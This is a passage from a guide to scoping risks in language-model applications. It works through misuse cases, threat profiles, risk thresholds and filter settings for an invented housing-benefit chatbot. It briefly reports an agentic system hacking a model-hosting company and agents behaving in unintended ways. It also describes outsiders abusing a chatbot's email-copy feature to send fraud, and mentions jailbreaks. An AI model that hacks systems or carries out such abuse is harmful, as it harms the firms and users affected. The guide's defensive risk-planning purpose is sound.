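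People in acute distress account for only 500 of the 100,000 conversations each month, but they change how the office rates its risks. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for sending in a payslip, most claimants will lose some time and have to phone the office, but someone with a court date on Thursday may lose their home. The office should therefore treat errors about deadlines as severe, even though they are minor in most conversations. It should also change the order of information in the chatbot's answers, because a full explanation of the rules with a helpline number in the last line would suit most users but repeat the mistake in the anorexia case.

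These users are also easy to miss. If staff read 200 conversations at random, they should expect to find one from a person in distress, but they have a 37% chance of finding none (0.995 to the power of 200). If they read 2,000 and found ten, the true monthly figure could plausibly be from about 240 to 920. Searching the logs for words such as "eviction" would find more cases with less reading, but it would miss people who don't use those words. To find them, the office will have to rely on the debt advisers, who know how people in trouble phrase a question when they are ashamed to say why they are asking.

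## Anticipating misuse

User profiles describe the people a team wants to help. To plan for misuse, the team also has to describe people who would use the application for purposes it didn't intend, and people who would use it carelessly enough to hurt someone. Software engineers have had a method for this since the late 1990s, and it needs few changes for language models.

### From use cases to misuse cases

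A use case describes one complete interaction between a system and a user, such as checking a bank balance at a cash machine. In 1999, McDermott and Fox proposed the abuse case in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*. An abuse case describes an interaction that harms the system, a user or someone else with a stake in the system. The description must include the harm. An intruder who obtains a secret key hasn't hurt anyone yet, so the abuse case should also describe what he does with it, such as posting it on a public website. Similarly, "a user gets round the chatbot's instructions" is incomplete until the team adds what the user does next and who is harmed.

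Engineers usually identify an ordinary user in a word or two, but McDermott and Fox wanted a hostile user's resources, skills and objectives described as well. Their example was an online laboratory where students practise breaking into computers. One outside attacker, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with tools that other people wrote and spends about 24 hours on an attack. Another, the "Nazgul", has superb technical skills and an organisation's budget, and may spend 90 days. These details affect which protections are good enough. In 1999, a 40-bit encryption key might have stopped the Script Kiddie, but not the Nazgul.

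Two years later, Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, started from the system's ordinary functions, because a system with no use cannot be misused. In their online shop, anyone can register as a customer, so a vandal can register over and over until the system fails. They also pointed out that a function's true cost includes the protection it needs, so if a handy but inessential function makes a dangerous misuse possible, the team may do better to drop it. At this stage, they wanted teams to record what must not happen and choose the defences later. The record then shows why each defence exists, and the team can return to it if somebody publishes an easier attack.

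Teams can follow this method mechanically and learn little. Dashti and Radomirović (2018), in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, criticise "orphan" misuse cases, which engineers copy from lists of well-known attacks without looking at their own system. Their example is a political party's website that won't register the same email address twice. A standard list would suggest attacks on the site's database. Dashti and Radomirović instead examined the registration step and noticed that anyone could enter a public figure's address and learn from the error message whether that person had an account, and so probably sympathised with the party.

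A team that lists only "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" in its scope has written orphan misuse cases, because it hasn't explained what anyone would gain by attacking this particular chatbot. It should still test for both.

The method's inventors had little evidence that it worked. McDermott and Fox wrote of their "limited experience", and Sindre and Opdahl had tried misuse cases only on small examples. The main arguments for the method are that it takes little effort and that people without security training can follow it.

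### NIST's threat profile

NIST's draft AI 800-1 divides a threat profile into four fields. The draft covers deliberate misuse of general-purpose models that threatens public safety, but an application team can use the same fields for smaller harms. The example in this table is invented.

| Field | What the team records | A criminal who uses a writing assistant to send false invoices |
|---|---|---|
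| Actor | Who might misuse the model | One person with ordinary computer skills |
| Chain of tasks | Every step needed to cause the harm | Choose firms, find out who pays their bills, write the emails, receive the payments, move the money |
| Relevance of the model | How much it helps with each step | A lot with writing, a little with research, not at all with bank accounts |
| Harm | What the actor could achieve with its help | Small firms lose money |

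The team has to write out the chain of tasks because a model often helps with only some of the steps, and the effect of that help depends on what was limiting the criminal. Suppose the assistant lets him write ten times as many emails, but he has only enough bank accounts to receive five payments a week. If he was already receiving five, he won't steal any more than before. But if his emails were failing because of his poor English, the same assistant could make the fraud profitable.

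One ability may need several profiles. NIST's example is a model that finds flaws in software, because a criminal gang and a national government would use it differently. NIST recommends drawing on real data, case studies and expert opinion.

The team then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST wants the team to count only the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If firms lost £100,000 a year to false invoices before the assistant existed and £130,000 afterwards, the assistant's marginal risk is at most £30,000 a year, and less if something else contributed to the rise.

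Comparing a product with existing AI tools is a fair way to judge that one product, but it can hide the harm that similar products cause together. If criminals could switch between ten similar assistants, each company could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even though the ten together had caused the whole £30,000. A team that makes this comparison should therefore also compare its product with a world that has no such tools.

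NIST also advises the team to consider how many hostile people there are, what motivates them, and whether they are willing and able to do harm. The team should account for existing barriers, such as materials that are hard to buy, and for how well society can defend itself. For example, a bank that delays the first payment to a new account makes false invoices less profitable, whatever the assistant writes. Whenever the team uses its estimate, it should state which parts are uncertain.

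These considerations do not provide a method for calculating the estimates. Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, commented on the first draft in a personal capacity and asked NIST to add advice on how to make them. The second draft lists more considerations, but two careful teams could still follow it and reach very different numbers.

### Four kinds of misuser

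Sindre and Opdahl's template records whether misuse is accidental or intended, while McDermott and Fox focus on skill, time and backing. Together, these distinctions give four rough classes.

| Class | What the person wants | Effort and skill | Example at the housing-benefit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless misuse | Honest help | None beyond normal use | A relative passes on an answer without checking it |
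| Casual provocation | Amusement or a screenshot to share | A few minutes, with tricks found online | A bored user gets the chatbot to insult a minister |
| Motivated abuse | Money, revenge or some other advantage | Hours or days, and a willingness to try again | A fraudster looks for a way to reach claimants |
| Expert attack | Whatever an employer or buyer is paying for | Weeks, with specially made tools | A skilled group tries to steal claimants' records |

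Careless misuse is easy to forget because there is no attacker to imagine. Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* gives the example of drivers who briefly leave their car with the keys in the ignition and the engine running. They mean no harm, but they give a thief an opportunity. Likewise, a claimant who types her bank details into a chatbot that doesn't need them creates a record worth stealing.

Casual provocation probably accounts for most of the 1,000 attempts the housing-benefit office sees each month. A fraudster who made five careful attempts would barely change that total but could do more damage than everyone else combined. The office therefore shouldn't rank its threats by number of attempts.

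### How skilled an attacker to plan for

Goh and colleagues test for simple or common attacks by "an average or reasonably knowledgeable user". They argue that a development team benefits from a rough measure of how easily its application breaks, even though nobody can guarantee a language model's safety against a practically unlimited range of prompts. Their tests cover casual provocation and motivated abuse by less determined users.

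The choice was reasonable for their pilot, which tested two public-facing chatbots and judged the text of their replies. If someone gets a government chatbot to say something offensive, the agency will be embarrassed, but it can apologise and fix the fault. Goh and colleagues also warn that even a perfect score does not rule out risk.

The standard is too weak when one success could do serious damage. If a chatbot can move money or open private records, a criminal has a reason to keep trying long after an average user would lose interest.

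It can also go out of date. McDermott and Fox's Script Kiddie has little skill but uses tools made by experts. Once an expert publishes a working method, a reasonably knowledgeable user can copy it. NIST therefore tells developers to consider what information about bypassing their safeguards might become public.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, weaken the standard further. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) reports a prediction from a security conference that attackers will increasingly hack companies' AI agents rather than their staff. The article appeared after OpenAI disclosed that its agentic system had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios adds that many recent cases involved agents behaving in unintended ways, not hacking each other to get into an organisation, so the prediction has yet to come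 true on a large scale. Even so, a person of average skill can now ask an agent to make thousands of attempts, and impatience used to be one of the main reasons such people failed.

One of IMDA's recommended measures helps with this choice. For undesirable content and data leaks, IMDA advises testing how easy a bad output is to obtain, as well as what it contains and how often it appears. If a plain question releases a claimant's address, a careless user could obtain it by accident. If getting the address takes a day of persistent effort, the team mainly has to worry about people with a motive. The housing-benefit office could reasonably plan for an average user when considering rude replies and for a determined criminal when considering anything to do with money.

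### Misuse through ordinary features

A dishonest person may find an application's normal functions more useful than getting a chatbot to say something forbidden. CREX, the start-up that produces carbon reports for hotels, worried that users would push for "0 emission" results. According to IMDA's *Team CREX*, the platform turns bills and purchase records into "trust signals", which AI search and booking systems can use to rank hotels. A lower figure could bring in more guests, so CREX's paying customers have a motive to cheat. This would harm guests, auditors and honest competitors, none of whom use the platform.

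CREX connected its model to a verified database of emission factors, which convert quantities such as units of electricity into carbon emissions, and added human checks. The database gives the model less room to invent a figure or agree to a false one, but it would not stop a hotel from uploading only nine of its twelve monthly electricity bills. If the bills were equal, the reported emissions from electricity would fall by a quarter, even though every calculation in the report would be correct. A reviewer could catch this by checking for missing months, but only if someone had anticipated the omission. CREX had not yet begun formally tracking invented figures, so the evidence for its safeguards is mainly the company's own impression that results had improved.

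Many customer-service chatbots offer to email users a copy of the conversation. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that outsiders could use this feature to send fraudulent messages to other people, in one case from the company's own support address. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for this and related discoveries over a few weekends. The two think most security teams would note the simplest version of the problem but not treat it as urgent.

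In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take, as well as what it can say. Heaton's firm sells reviews of this kind, but a team can make the list itself in about an hour. As with CREX, a filter for offensive language would be little help, because the harm comes from emailing a conversation to the wrong person.

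A team could have foreseen the email problem. In 2018, Dashti and Radomirović worked through a very similar case on paper. To stop the party's website from revealing who had an account, they replaced the error message with a confirmation email. They then analyzed the email as a new feature, saw that anyone could use it to send unwanted mail to strangers, and proposed limiting the number of messages to each address. They found the second problem because they repeated the analysis after adding a safeguard, a step that a busy team could easily skip.

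### Software that helps people imagine harm

Anticipating misuse takes imagination, and researchers have built several tools to help. *Farsight* (2024) describes one that shows developers reports of past AI incidents relevant to their project. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the product, who could be affected and how they might be harmed.

The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts for language models. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then spent up to 25 minutes listing the possible harms of a program that detects toxic language, using one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined Microsoft's guide to harm modelling with a published list of harms. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally,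 all participants listed the possible harms of an article summariser without help.

Between the first and last exercises, the average number of harms listed rose by 2.42 in the Farsight group and 3.00 in the Farsight Lite group, but fell by 0.14 in the group with the document. That group had just as much practice, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the other groups' improvement.

The quality of the harms did not measurably change, as average ratings of their likelihood and severity stayed about the same. The ratings came from seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, and none knew which aid the participant had used. The raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real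 improvement or decline. The experiment therefore shows that people can list more harms shortly after using the tool, but not that they think of the harms that matter, let alone that they build safer products.

A longer list also takes more work to prioritize. Practitioners who tried *Privy* (2025), a tool for foreseeing privacy risks in AI products, asked for help deciding which risks to deal with first. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) addresses part of this problem by ranking 2,034 past incidents in order of relevance to a new product. The system compares eight features, such as the field of use, the intended users and the type of output, and measures how similar the written descriptions are.

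A language model preferred RiskLens's recommendations to those of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of these verdicts against human judgement, but a language model had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system's ranking. The result may therefore reflect language models' judgements of relevance as much as usefulness to a team. Tang and colleagues then watched 21 people familiar with AI use the tool. Participants considered a broader range of risks and relied more on past incidents to justify their judgements. Their comments led to 13 more features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the preference rate rose to 91.4%. But the comparison now used criteria drawn from the same comments, so the rise is not clear evidence of a better system. Both percentages measure relevance, and a highly relevant incident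 may still be unlikely to happen again.

Other tools focus on who takes part and when. *AI LEGO* (2025) gives non-developers a checklist and descriptions of affected users to help them spot harmful design choices early. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) describes a study in which thinking about harm early changed how professional designers understood the problem they were solving, rather than only adding restrictions to a finished idea. If this holds more widely, it is a good reason to consider harm before the design is fixed.

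*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI (RAI) are more likely to volunteer for such studies, and that earlier studies did not control for this. A developer who regards the exercise as a chore might accept the first five suggestions and stop there. The housing-benefit office could use one of these tools to lengthen its list, but it should ask its fraud investigators and the local debt advisers which entries to keep.

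### Two threat profiles for the housing-benefit office

Suppose the office plans to let users email themselves a copy of their conversation, since claimants may want a record of what the chatbot told them. The staff write one profile for a careless user and one for a hostile user who would exploit the feature. They add the main points from NIST's risk assessment to the four profile fields.

| | Careless: a rushed support worker | Hostile: a fraudster |
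|---|---|---|
| Actor | A charity worker with good intentions and too many clients | One person or a small group with ordinary technical skills |
| Motive and number | Wants to save time; several hundred in the area | Wants money; number unknown |
| Chain of tasks | Ask about a client's deadline, leave out a fact that changes it, pass on the answer unchecked; the client then acts too late | Obtain claimants' email addresses, send them a false message, persuade them to reveal bank details, take the money |
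| What the chatbot adds | A quick and confident answer that the worker may not think to check | The office's real address, which makes the message more convincing; no help with the other steps |
| Harm | The client loses benefit and perhaps a home | Claimants lose money and stop trusting the office's emails |
| What could happen anyway | The worker misreads the website | The fraudster writes from a lookalike address |
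| Existing barriers | The link to the official page; the client's own letters | Banks' security checks; claimants' suspicion |
| Main uncertainty | How often workers skip the check | Whether anyone will try |

To rank the two, the office guesses that support workers ask the chatbot 2,000 questions a month and pass on wrong advice in 5% of cases, compared with 3% when they read the website themselves. The chatbot would therefore add 40 pieces of wrong advice a month. If one in ten of those costs a client money, four clients would lose money each month, or 48 a year.

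A fraudster might reach 5,000 claimants in one campaign. The office guesses that 2% of them (100 people) would give their details to someone writing from its real address, but only 0.2% (10 people) to someone writing from a lookalike, so the feature would add 90 victims. If such a campaign happened once every four years, the feature would add an average of 22.5 victims a year.

On these figures the careless support worker ranks first, and the possibility of eviction strengthens the case for that ranking. But the order could easily change. The fraudster would harm more people than the support worker if campaigns came slightly more often than once every two years, and the office has no good way to rule that out.

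The ranking also doesn't determine what the office should do first. To reduce careless mistakes, it will have to talk to support workers, rewrite answers about deadlines and test the new versions, which could take months. It can deal with the fraudster before launch by dropping the email feature and letting users save the conversation on their own phones. Claimants would still have their record, and a fraudster would again have to write from a lookalike address.

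## Setting the risk tolerance

The housing-benefit office has ranked its two threats, but it still has to decide how many victims or lost claims it would accept. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, does not prescribe a risk tolerance because the right level depends heavily on the use. Where a field has no rules of its own, NIST expects each organisation to define a reasonable tolerance for itself.

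### From "we do not accept X" to a pass mark

The International Organization for Standardization published standard definitions of risk management terms in 2022, and India adopted them unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or keep. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has acted to reduce it, and it can include risks that nobody has identified. Risk tolerance is the readiness to bear residual risk to achieve an objective. Under the standard, the people affected by a decision have a risk tolerance too, so claimants may be less willing than the office to accept wrong answers. A threshold expresses a risk tolerance as a pass mark on a particular test.

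A risk appetite is usually too vague to test. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives invented examples of how to make one measurable. A retailer's leaders want as few website disruptions as possible, so its regional managers may allow outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. A university accepts that students will lose some laptops and sets the limit at 10%, but that limit holds only while the university bans sensitive data from those laptops.

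Suppose the housing-benefit office's managers say they will not accept wrong advice about deadlines. Before testing this, the office has to decide which answers count as wrong, what questions to ask and how many failures to allow. It might write 300 questions about deadlines and have a housing officer mark the chatbot's answers against the published rules. A claimant who is given a date that is too late could lose their home, while a date that is too early mostly causes unnecessary hurry. The office might therefore fail the chatbot if it ever gives a date that is too late, but allow up to six answers that give an early date or no date.

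If the remaining risk is above the tolerance, Quinn and colleagues suggest reducing it further or sharing it, for example through insurance. If neither is enough, the team can ask managers to reconsider the tolerance, or avoid the risk by redesigning the system. Insurance is less useful here than in cybersecurity, because it might cover the office's costs but wouldn't give an evicted family their home back.

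### Hard limits and the meaning of zero

IMDA advises teams to look for failures that would be unacceptable even if rare. It calls the thresholds for these failures "hard-gates" and applies them to severe or irreversible harm. For illegal content, such as terrorist material, and for high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, the pass mark is zero failures on the benchmark. IMDA also includes pass marks set by regulation, which may allow some failures, and gives the example of a rule that requires a fraud-detection system to be 95% accurate.

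IMDA's standard of zero failures covers only known cases. The team fixes every failure that the benchmark reveals, then tests again until none remain. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so nobody can promise that it will never produce a particular kind of answer. IMDA acknowledges that the application may still fail in unusual cases after passing. The evaluator can also miss a failure, as Goh and colleagues point out.

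Even this limited promise depends on how the team tests. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 50 runs, the model has a 98% chance of passing a single run and an 82% chance of passing ten in a row, so the team should state how many times it ran each prompt. IMDA recommends repeating tests and looking at the worst score as well as the average. A team could also pass by blocking the exact wording of the prompts that failed, so it should retest with new wordings.

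A limit of zero known failures also gives a team an incentive to search less, because it will pass more easily if it finds fewer failures. To counter this, the office could ask people outside the development team to write some of the prompts, and it could add every serious failure from real use to the test.

### Comparisons for everything else

Most failures don't justify a limit of zero. When no absolute threshold is obvious, IMDA suggests comparing the application with something else. The last column of this table adds a weakness of each comparison.

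| Comparison | What IMDA considers reasonable | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | At least as good as the people who did the work before | People and chatbots make different mistakes |
| Similar applications | At least average, if not among the best | Most public rankings cover models, not applications |
| Base model | At least as safe as the model underneath | Tests of the model may omit the application's main risks |
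| Previous version | At least as safe as the last one | The last one may have been poor |
| Quick sample | A level that the team sets after a small first test | What the application can achieve may not be good enough |

The housing-benefit office could compare the chatbot with its telephone staff, who answer the same questions, but NIST warns that human baselines are difficult to set up systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. If the staff and the chatbot each give wrong answers 2% of the time, the staff's mistakes may be scattered across many subjects, while the chatbot may misread one rule about carers and give the same wrong answer to every carer who asks. Carers would then be much worse off with the chatbot, despite the equal error rates.

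### When a threshold may change

IMDA wants teams to set thresholds before testing, partly because doing so makes them think explicitly about what they would accept. After testing, a team may tighten a threshold if the harms are worse than it expected, or relax one if it can justify the change, for example because it has added a safeguard that catches errors later. If the office decided that staff would check every answer about deadlines before sending it, the office could tolerate more mistakes in the chatbot's drafts. The office could not relax the threshold simply because the chatbot had failed.

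Goh and colleagues suggest a looser approach, in which a team uses its first test results as a baseline for later improvement and reads the failures to decide whether they are tolerable. This makes sense for a new kind of application, where any threshold chosen in advance would be a guess. IMDA's quick sample serves much the same purpose. A team can get most of the benefit of both approaches by running a small sample, setting the threshold, and then testing with new prompts. It should set its hard limits before running the sample, because they depend on the severity of the harm rather than the chatbot's performance.

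### The 95% default in Litmus

Goh and colleagues did not recommend a general pass mark in 2025, when GovTech was developing Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus now has one. According to IMDA, it offers 1,600 prompts on subjects including security, specialised advice, undesirable content and politics. By default, an application passes if at least 95% of its responses are safe, so a chatbot could respond unsafely to 80 of the 1,600 prompts and still pass. Agencies can change the threshold.

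IMDA's reason for the default is that most people who use government chatbots mean no harm and are unlikely to try sophisticated or persistent attacks, so a chatbot mainly has to resist casual attempts to derail it. The test also includes some slightly more complex attempts, because skilled and motivated attackers will occasionally appear. IMDA accepts that no application can stop every highly creative or improbable attack, so it tolerates some failures.

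These are good reasons to tolerate some failures, but they don't explain why the figure should be 95% and not 90% or 98%. The point about harmless users is also about how often hostile prompts arrive in real life, which the score doesn't measure. A chatbot that faces ten attacks a month and one that faces 10,000 could both score 95%.

An overall score can also hide a weakness in one subject. If Litmus had 400 prompts on each of the four subjects, a chatbot could fail 80 of the prompts on specialised advice and pass all the others. It would score 80% on advice but 95% overall. IMDA partly deals with this by requiring the team to investigate and fix every high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score. Goh and colleagues also suggest breaking results down by type of risk and severity.

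### From percentages to counts

A team can estimate how many failures a given safety percentage would allow by multiplying the failure rate by the number of attempts. If people make N attempts in a given period and the chatbot responds safely to a share s of them, the expected number of failures is N × (1 − s). The housing-benefit office faces 1,000 hostile attempts a month, so it can expect 1,000 × (1 − s) failures a month.

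| Safe responses | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50 a month |
| 99% | 1% | 10 a month |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 a month |
| About 99.992% | About 0.008% | 1 a year |

The rate in the last row is one failure divided by the 12,000 attempts in a year. The office can set a threshold the same way, by deciding how many failures it could accept and dividing by the number of attempts. A test of 1,600 prompts is far too small to confirm a rate as low as the one in the last row.

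The counts are averages. If the office expects one failure a month, it will have two or more in about one month out of four by chance, so a single bad month is weak evidence that the chatbot has become worse. The counts also assume that real attempts are about as difficult to resist as the test prompts. Bored users may be less inventive than the people who wrote the test, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 2% if the chance per attempt is 0.1%.

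Ordinary conversations may cause more failures than hostile attempts. The office has 98,500 ordinary conversations a month. If 1% of them contained a wrong answer, 985 people would receive one, almost 20 times the number of failures that the 95% threshold allows on hostile attempts.

### Different limits for different failures

In this invented example, fifty rude replies a month would embarrass the office, but most recipients would have been trying to provoke the chatbot. The same number of dangerous replies to people in distress would be a scandal, so the office should set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

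| Failure | Conversations at risk each month | Limit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply to someone provoking the chatbot | 1,000 | 50 a month | 5% |
| Small error that leads to an extra phone call | 98,500 | 500 a month | About 0.5% |
| Deadline given too late | 5,000 | 1 a month | 0.02% |
| Dangerous reply to someone in acute distress | 500 | Hard limit | No known failures |

Under the Litmus default, 25 of the 500 people in distress could receive a dangerous reply each month. The limit on deadlines also fits the earlier pass mark, because a chatbot that gives no late dates in 300 test questions may still give an occasional one in 5,000 real conversations. If the office doubts that any model can write dates this reliably, it could have the chatbot copy them word for word from the official page.

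Some teams may prefer to combine everything into one weighted score. Suppose version A of the chatbot gives 50 rude replies, while version B gives 40 rude replies and one dangerous one. If a rude reply counts as 1 point and a dangerous reply as 100, A has 50 points and B has 140, so the office should choose A. If a dangerous reply counts as 5 points, B has 45 and the office should choose B. Whatever weight the office picks, a large enough reduction in rude replies would make up for a dangerous one. Weights can help a team decide what to fix first, but separate limits for each kind of reply are safer for deciding whether to release the chatbot.

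### Tolerable risk in British workplaces

Other safety fields have been setting limits like these for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, except in unusual circumstances. It usually asks for no further action on broadly acceptable risks, which people would regard as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks lie in between. People put up with them for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but expect them to be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

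HSE has published figures for the risk of death.

| Boundary | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in a million a year |
| Intolerable for a single accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site | More often than once in 5,000 years |

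HSE says these figures are guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and that the upper limits rarely matter because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,400 construction workers died at work. The figure for large accidents comes from a study of industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements, so even the most technical-looking of these figures depends on a political judgement about one place.

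The ALARP test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, requires an owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only after showing that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents and since withdrawn, shows how to put numbers on this. It valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It then multiplied the benefit by a factor that started at 1 and rose with the risk, with 10 mentioned as a possible maximum. Suppose a new valve would reduce the yearly chance of one death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 for 20 years. On average it would prevent 0.01 deaths, worth £16,500. With a factor of 10, the company would have to install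 the valve unless it cost more than £165,000.

The housing-benefit office can't use these figures, because few of its failures would kill anyone and there is no agreed monetary value for a lost home. It can still apply the principle that a team's duty to reduce risk doesn't end at the pass mark. If the chatbot passes with a score of 95% and a £500 change would halve the remaining failures, a team that only has to reach the pass mark can stop. Under ALARP, the team would have to make the change or show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

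ALARP also reduces the incentive not to look for failures. HSE expects employers to deal with hazards that are reasonably foreseeable, so an employer can't excuse itself just because it never checked. By the same standard, the office would be responsible for a failure it should have foreseen, even if no test had revealed it.

HSE also looks beyond averages. In the late 1990s, domestic and other uses of gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, below the line for broadly acceptable risk. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a much higher risk than the average. The 500 people in acute distress are in a similar position, since they make up too small a share of the office's conversations to affect an overall score much.

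### What a refusal costs

The main drawback of a stricter chatbot filter is often that it blocks legitimate questions. A chatbot that refused every question could get a perfect safety score, so Goh and colleagues want teams to measure usefulness separately. NIST warns in its Framework that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. In draft AI 800-1, NIST advises developers to compare the costs and benefits of safeguards, and to review their plans if a change in the expected benefits alters their risk tolerance.

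*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from Britain's HSE, requires a company to weigh the added risk against the benefit when a safety measure transfers risk to other people. For example, a factory that stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of a large tank may protect its neighbours but endanger the workers who change the drums. A chatbot's filter can likewise transfer risk from people who might receive a bad answer to people who now get no answer.

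Suppose a stricter filter would reduce the office's failures on hostile attempts from 50 a month to 10, but would also block 1% of the 99,000 legitimate conversations. It would prevent 40 bad replies and turn away 990 people. If it blocked people in distress at the same rate as everyone else, five of the 990 would be in acute distress. The real number could well be higher, because people who write about violence or self-harm use many of the words that trigger filters. The filter would do more harm than good if the 40 bad replies were merely rude, but if each would have sent a claimant's money to a stranger, the office might accept the refusals and have staff call the people turned away.

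The harm from a refusal also depends on where else the person can get help. A claimant whose question the chatbot blocks can phone staff during office hours, but may have nobody to ask at two in the morning. The office should therefore set a limit on false refusals, perhaps 200 a month, alongside its other limits, and require every refusal to include a 24-hour emergency number. The stricter filter would produce almost five times as many false refusals as that limit allows.

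## From the scope to the safeguards

The housing-benefit office's limit of 200 false refusals a month has already ruled out one filter. The rest of its scope can narrow the choice of safeguards in the same way.

### Matching safeguards to entries

UK AISI sorts protections against misuse into three classes. System safeguards, such as a filter on answers, stop people with access to the application from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep hostile people out, for instance by closing the account of someone who keeps attacking. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working, for instance through monthly tests of the filters against newly published jailbreaks.

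These classes are designed for hostile users. Much of the harm the office expects comes from well-meaning people, such as the support worker who passes on a wrong deadline, and closing accounts won't prevent that. The office also needs to consider changes to the product, such as a narrower task, fewer tools, human review or a sign-in step. The classes overlap, since a sign-in step both changes the product and controls access, but they help a team notice what it has left out.

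| Entry in the scope | Safeguard | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: questions about housing benefit | Decline to write emails, essays or code | Narrower task |
| User: claimant in acute distress | Put urgent help first and offer a member of staff | Change to the product |
| Setting: nobody checks answers before users see them | Copy deadlines word for word from the official page | Change to the product |
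| Misuse: fraudster sends messages from the office's address | Remove the email feature | Fewer tools |
| Misuse: bored user provokes the chatbot | Check each draft for abuse and replace bad ones | System |
| Misuse: one person makes thousands of attempts | Cap the number of messages, then suspend access | Access |
| Tolerance: 200 false refusals a month | Have staff review a sample of refusals and adjust the filter | Maintenance |

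The office can also read the table from right to left. If it can't find an entry for a safeguard it has already bought, either the scope has a gap or the office doesn't need the safeguard.

### Removing a feature or filtering it

NIST warns that safeguards against misuse are often brittle. A model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it. A team can avoid this weakness by removing a feature, because rewording a request can't bring the feature back.

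A rough calculation can help a team decide whether to keep a feature. Suppose that each month U people use the feature and hostile people try to abuse it A times. Each user gains a benefit v over the next best way of doing the same thing. A filter misses a share q of the abuse attempts, and each one it misses does harm m. The team should keep the feature only if Uv is greater than Aqm. Any legitimate uses that the filter blocks reduce Uv.

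If 3,000 claimants a month emailed themselves a copy of their conversation, each might gain only 20p worth of convenience, because they could save it on their phones instead. That comes to £7,200 a year. The office guessed earlier that the feature would add 22.5 fraud victims a year. If each lost £500, the total would be £11,250, so the office should remove the feature. A filter that stopped half the fraud would cut the loss to £5,625, and the feature would then be worth keeping. But if fraudsters ran a campaign every two years instead of every four, the loss would be back to £11,250 even with the filter. If the office removes the feature, it doesn't need to guess how often fraudsters will strike.

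Sometimes a team can remove only the dangerous part of a feature. The office could require claimants to sign in, and could send copies only to the address on their record, so that a fraudster couldn't choose who receives them. Filtering makes more sense when the harmful use and the main use are almost the same. The office can't stop the chatbot from answering questions about deadlines, because claimants come to it to ask them.

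### Where to set a filter

Many filters give each message a score, and the team chooses the score above which the filter acts. The right setting depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a message will lead to harm if the filter lets it through, m the cost of a missed harm, and c the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Letting the message through costs pm on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)c. The team should therefore block when pm > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

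p > c / (c + m).

| Cost of a missed harm compared with a false refusal | Block when the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 16.7% |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% |
| 100 times as high | 1.0% |

In the third row, blocking the messages would do less damage than allowing them, even though each is 95% likely to be innocent. Out of 1,000 messages with a 5% chance of harm, 50 would cause harm. If each harm is 20 times as bad as a false refusal, allowing all the messages would be as bad as 1,000 false refusals, while blocking them all would cause only 950.

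The team gets m and c from its scope. A rude reply to someone trying to provoke one might do no more harm than a refusal, while a payment to a stranger does far more. The harm of a refusal also varies from user to user. If turning away a claimant in acute distress is ten times as bad as turning away someone with a routine question, c rises from 1 to 10. With m still at 20, the setting for that claimant rises from 4.8% (1 divided by 21) to 33% (10 divided by 30).

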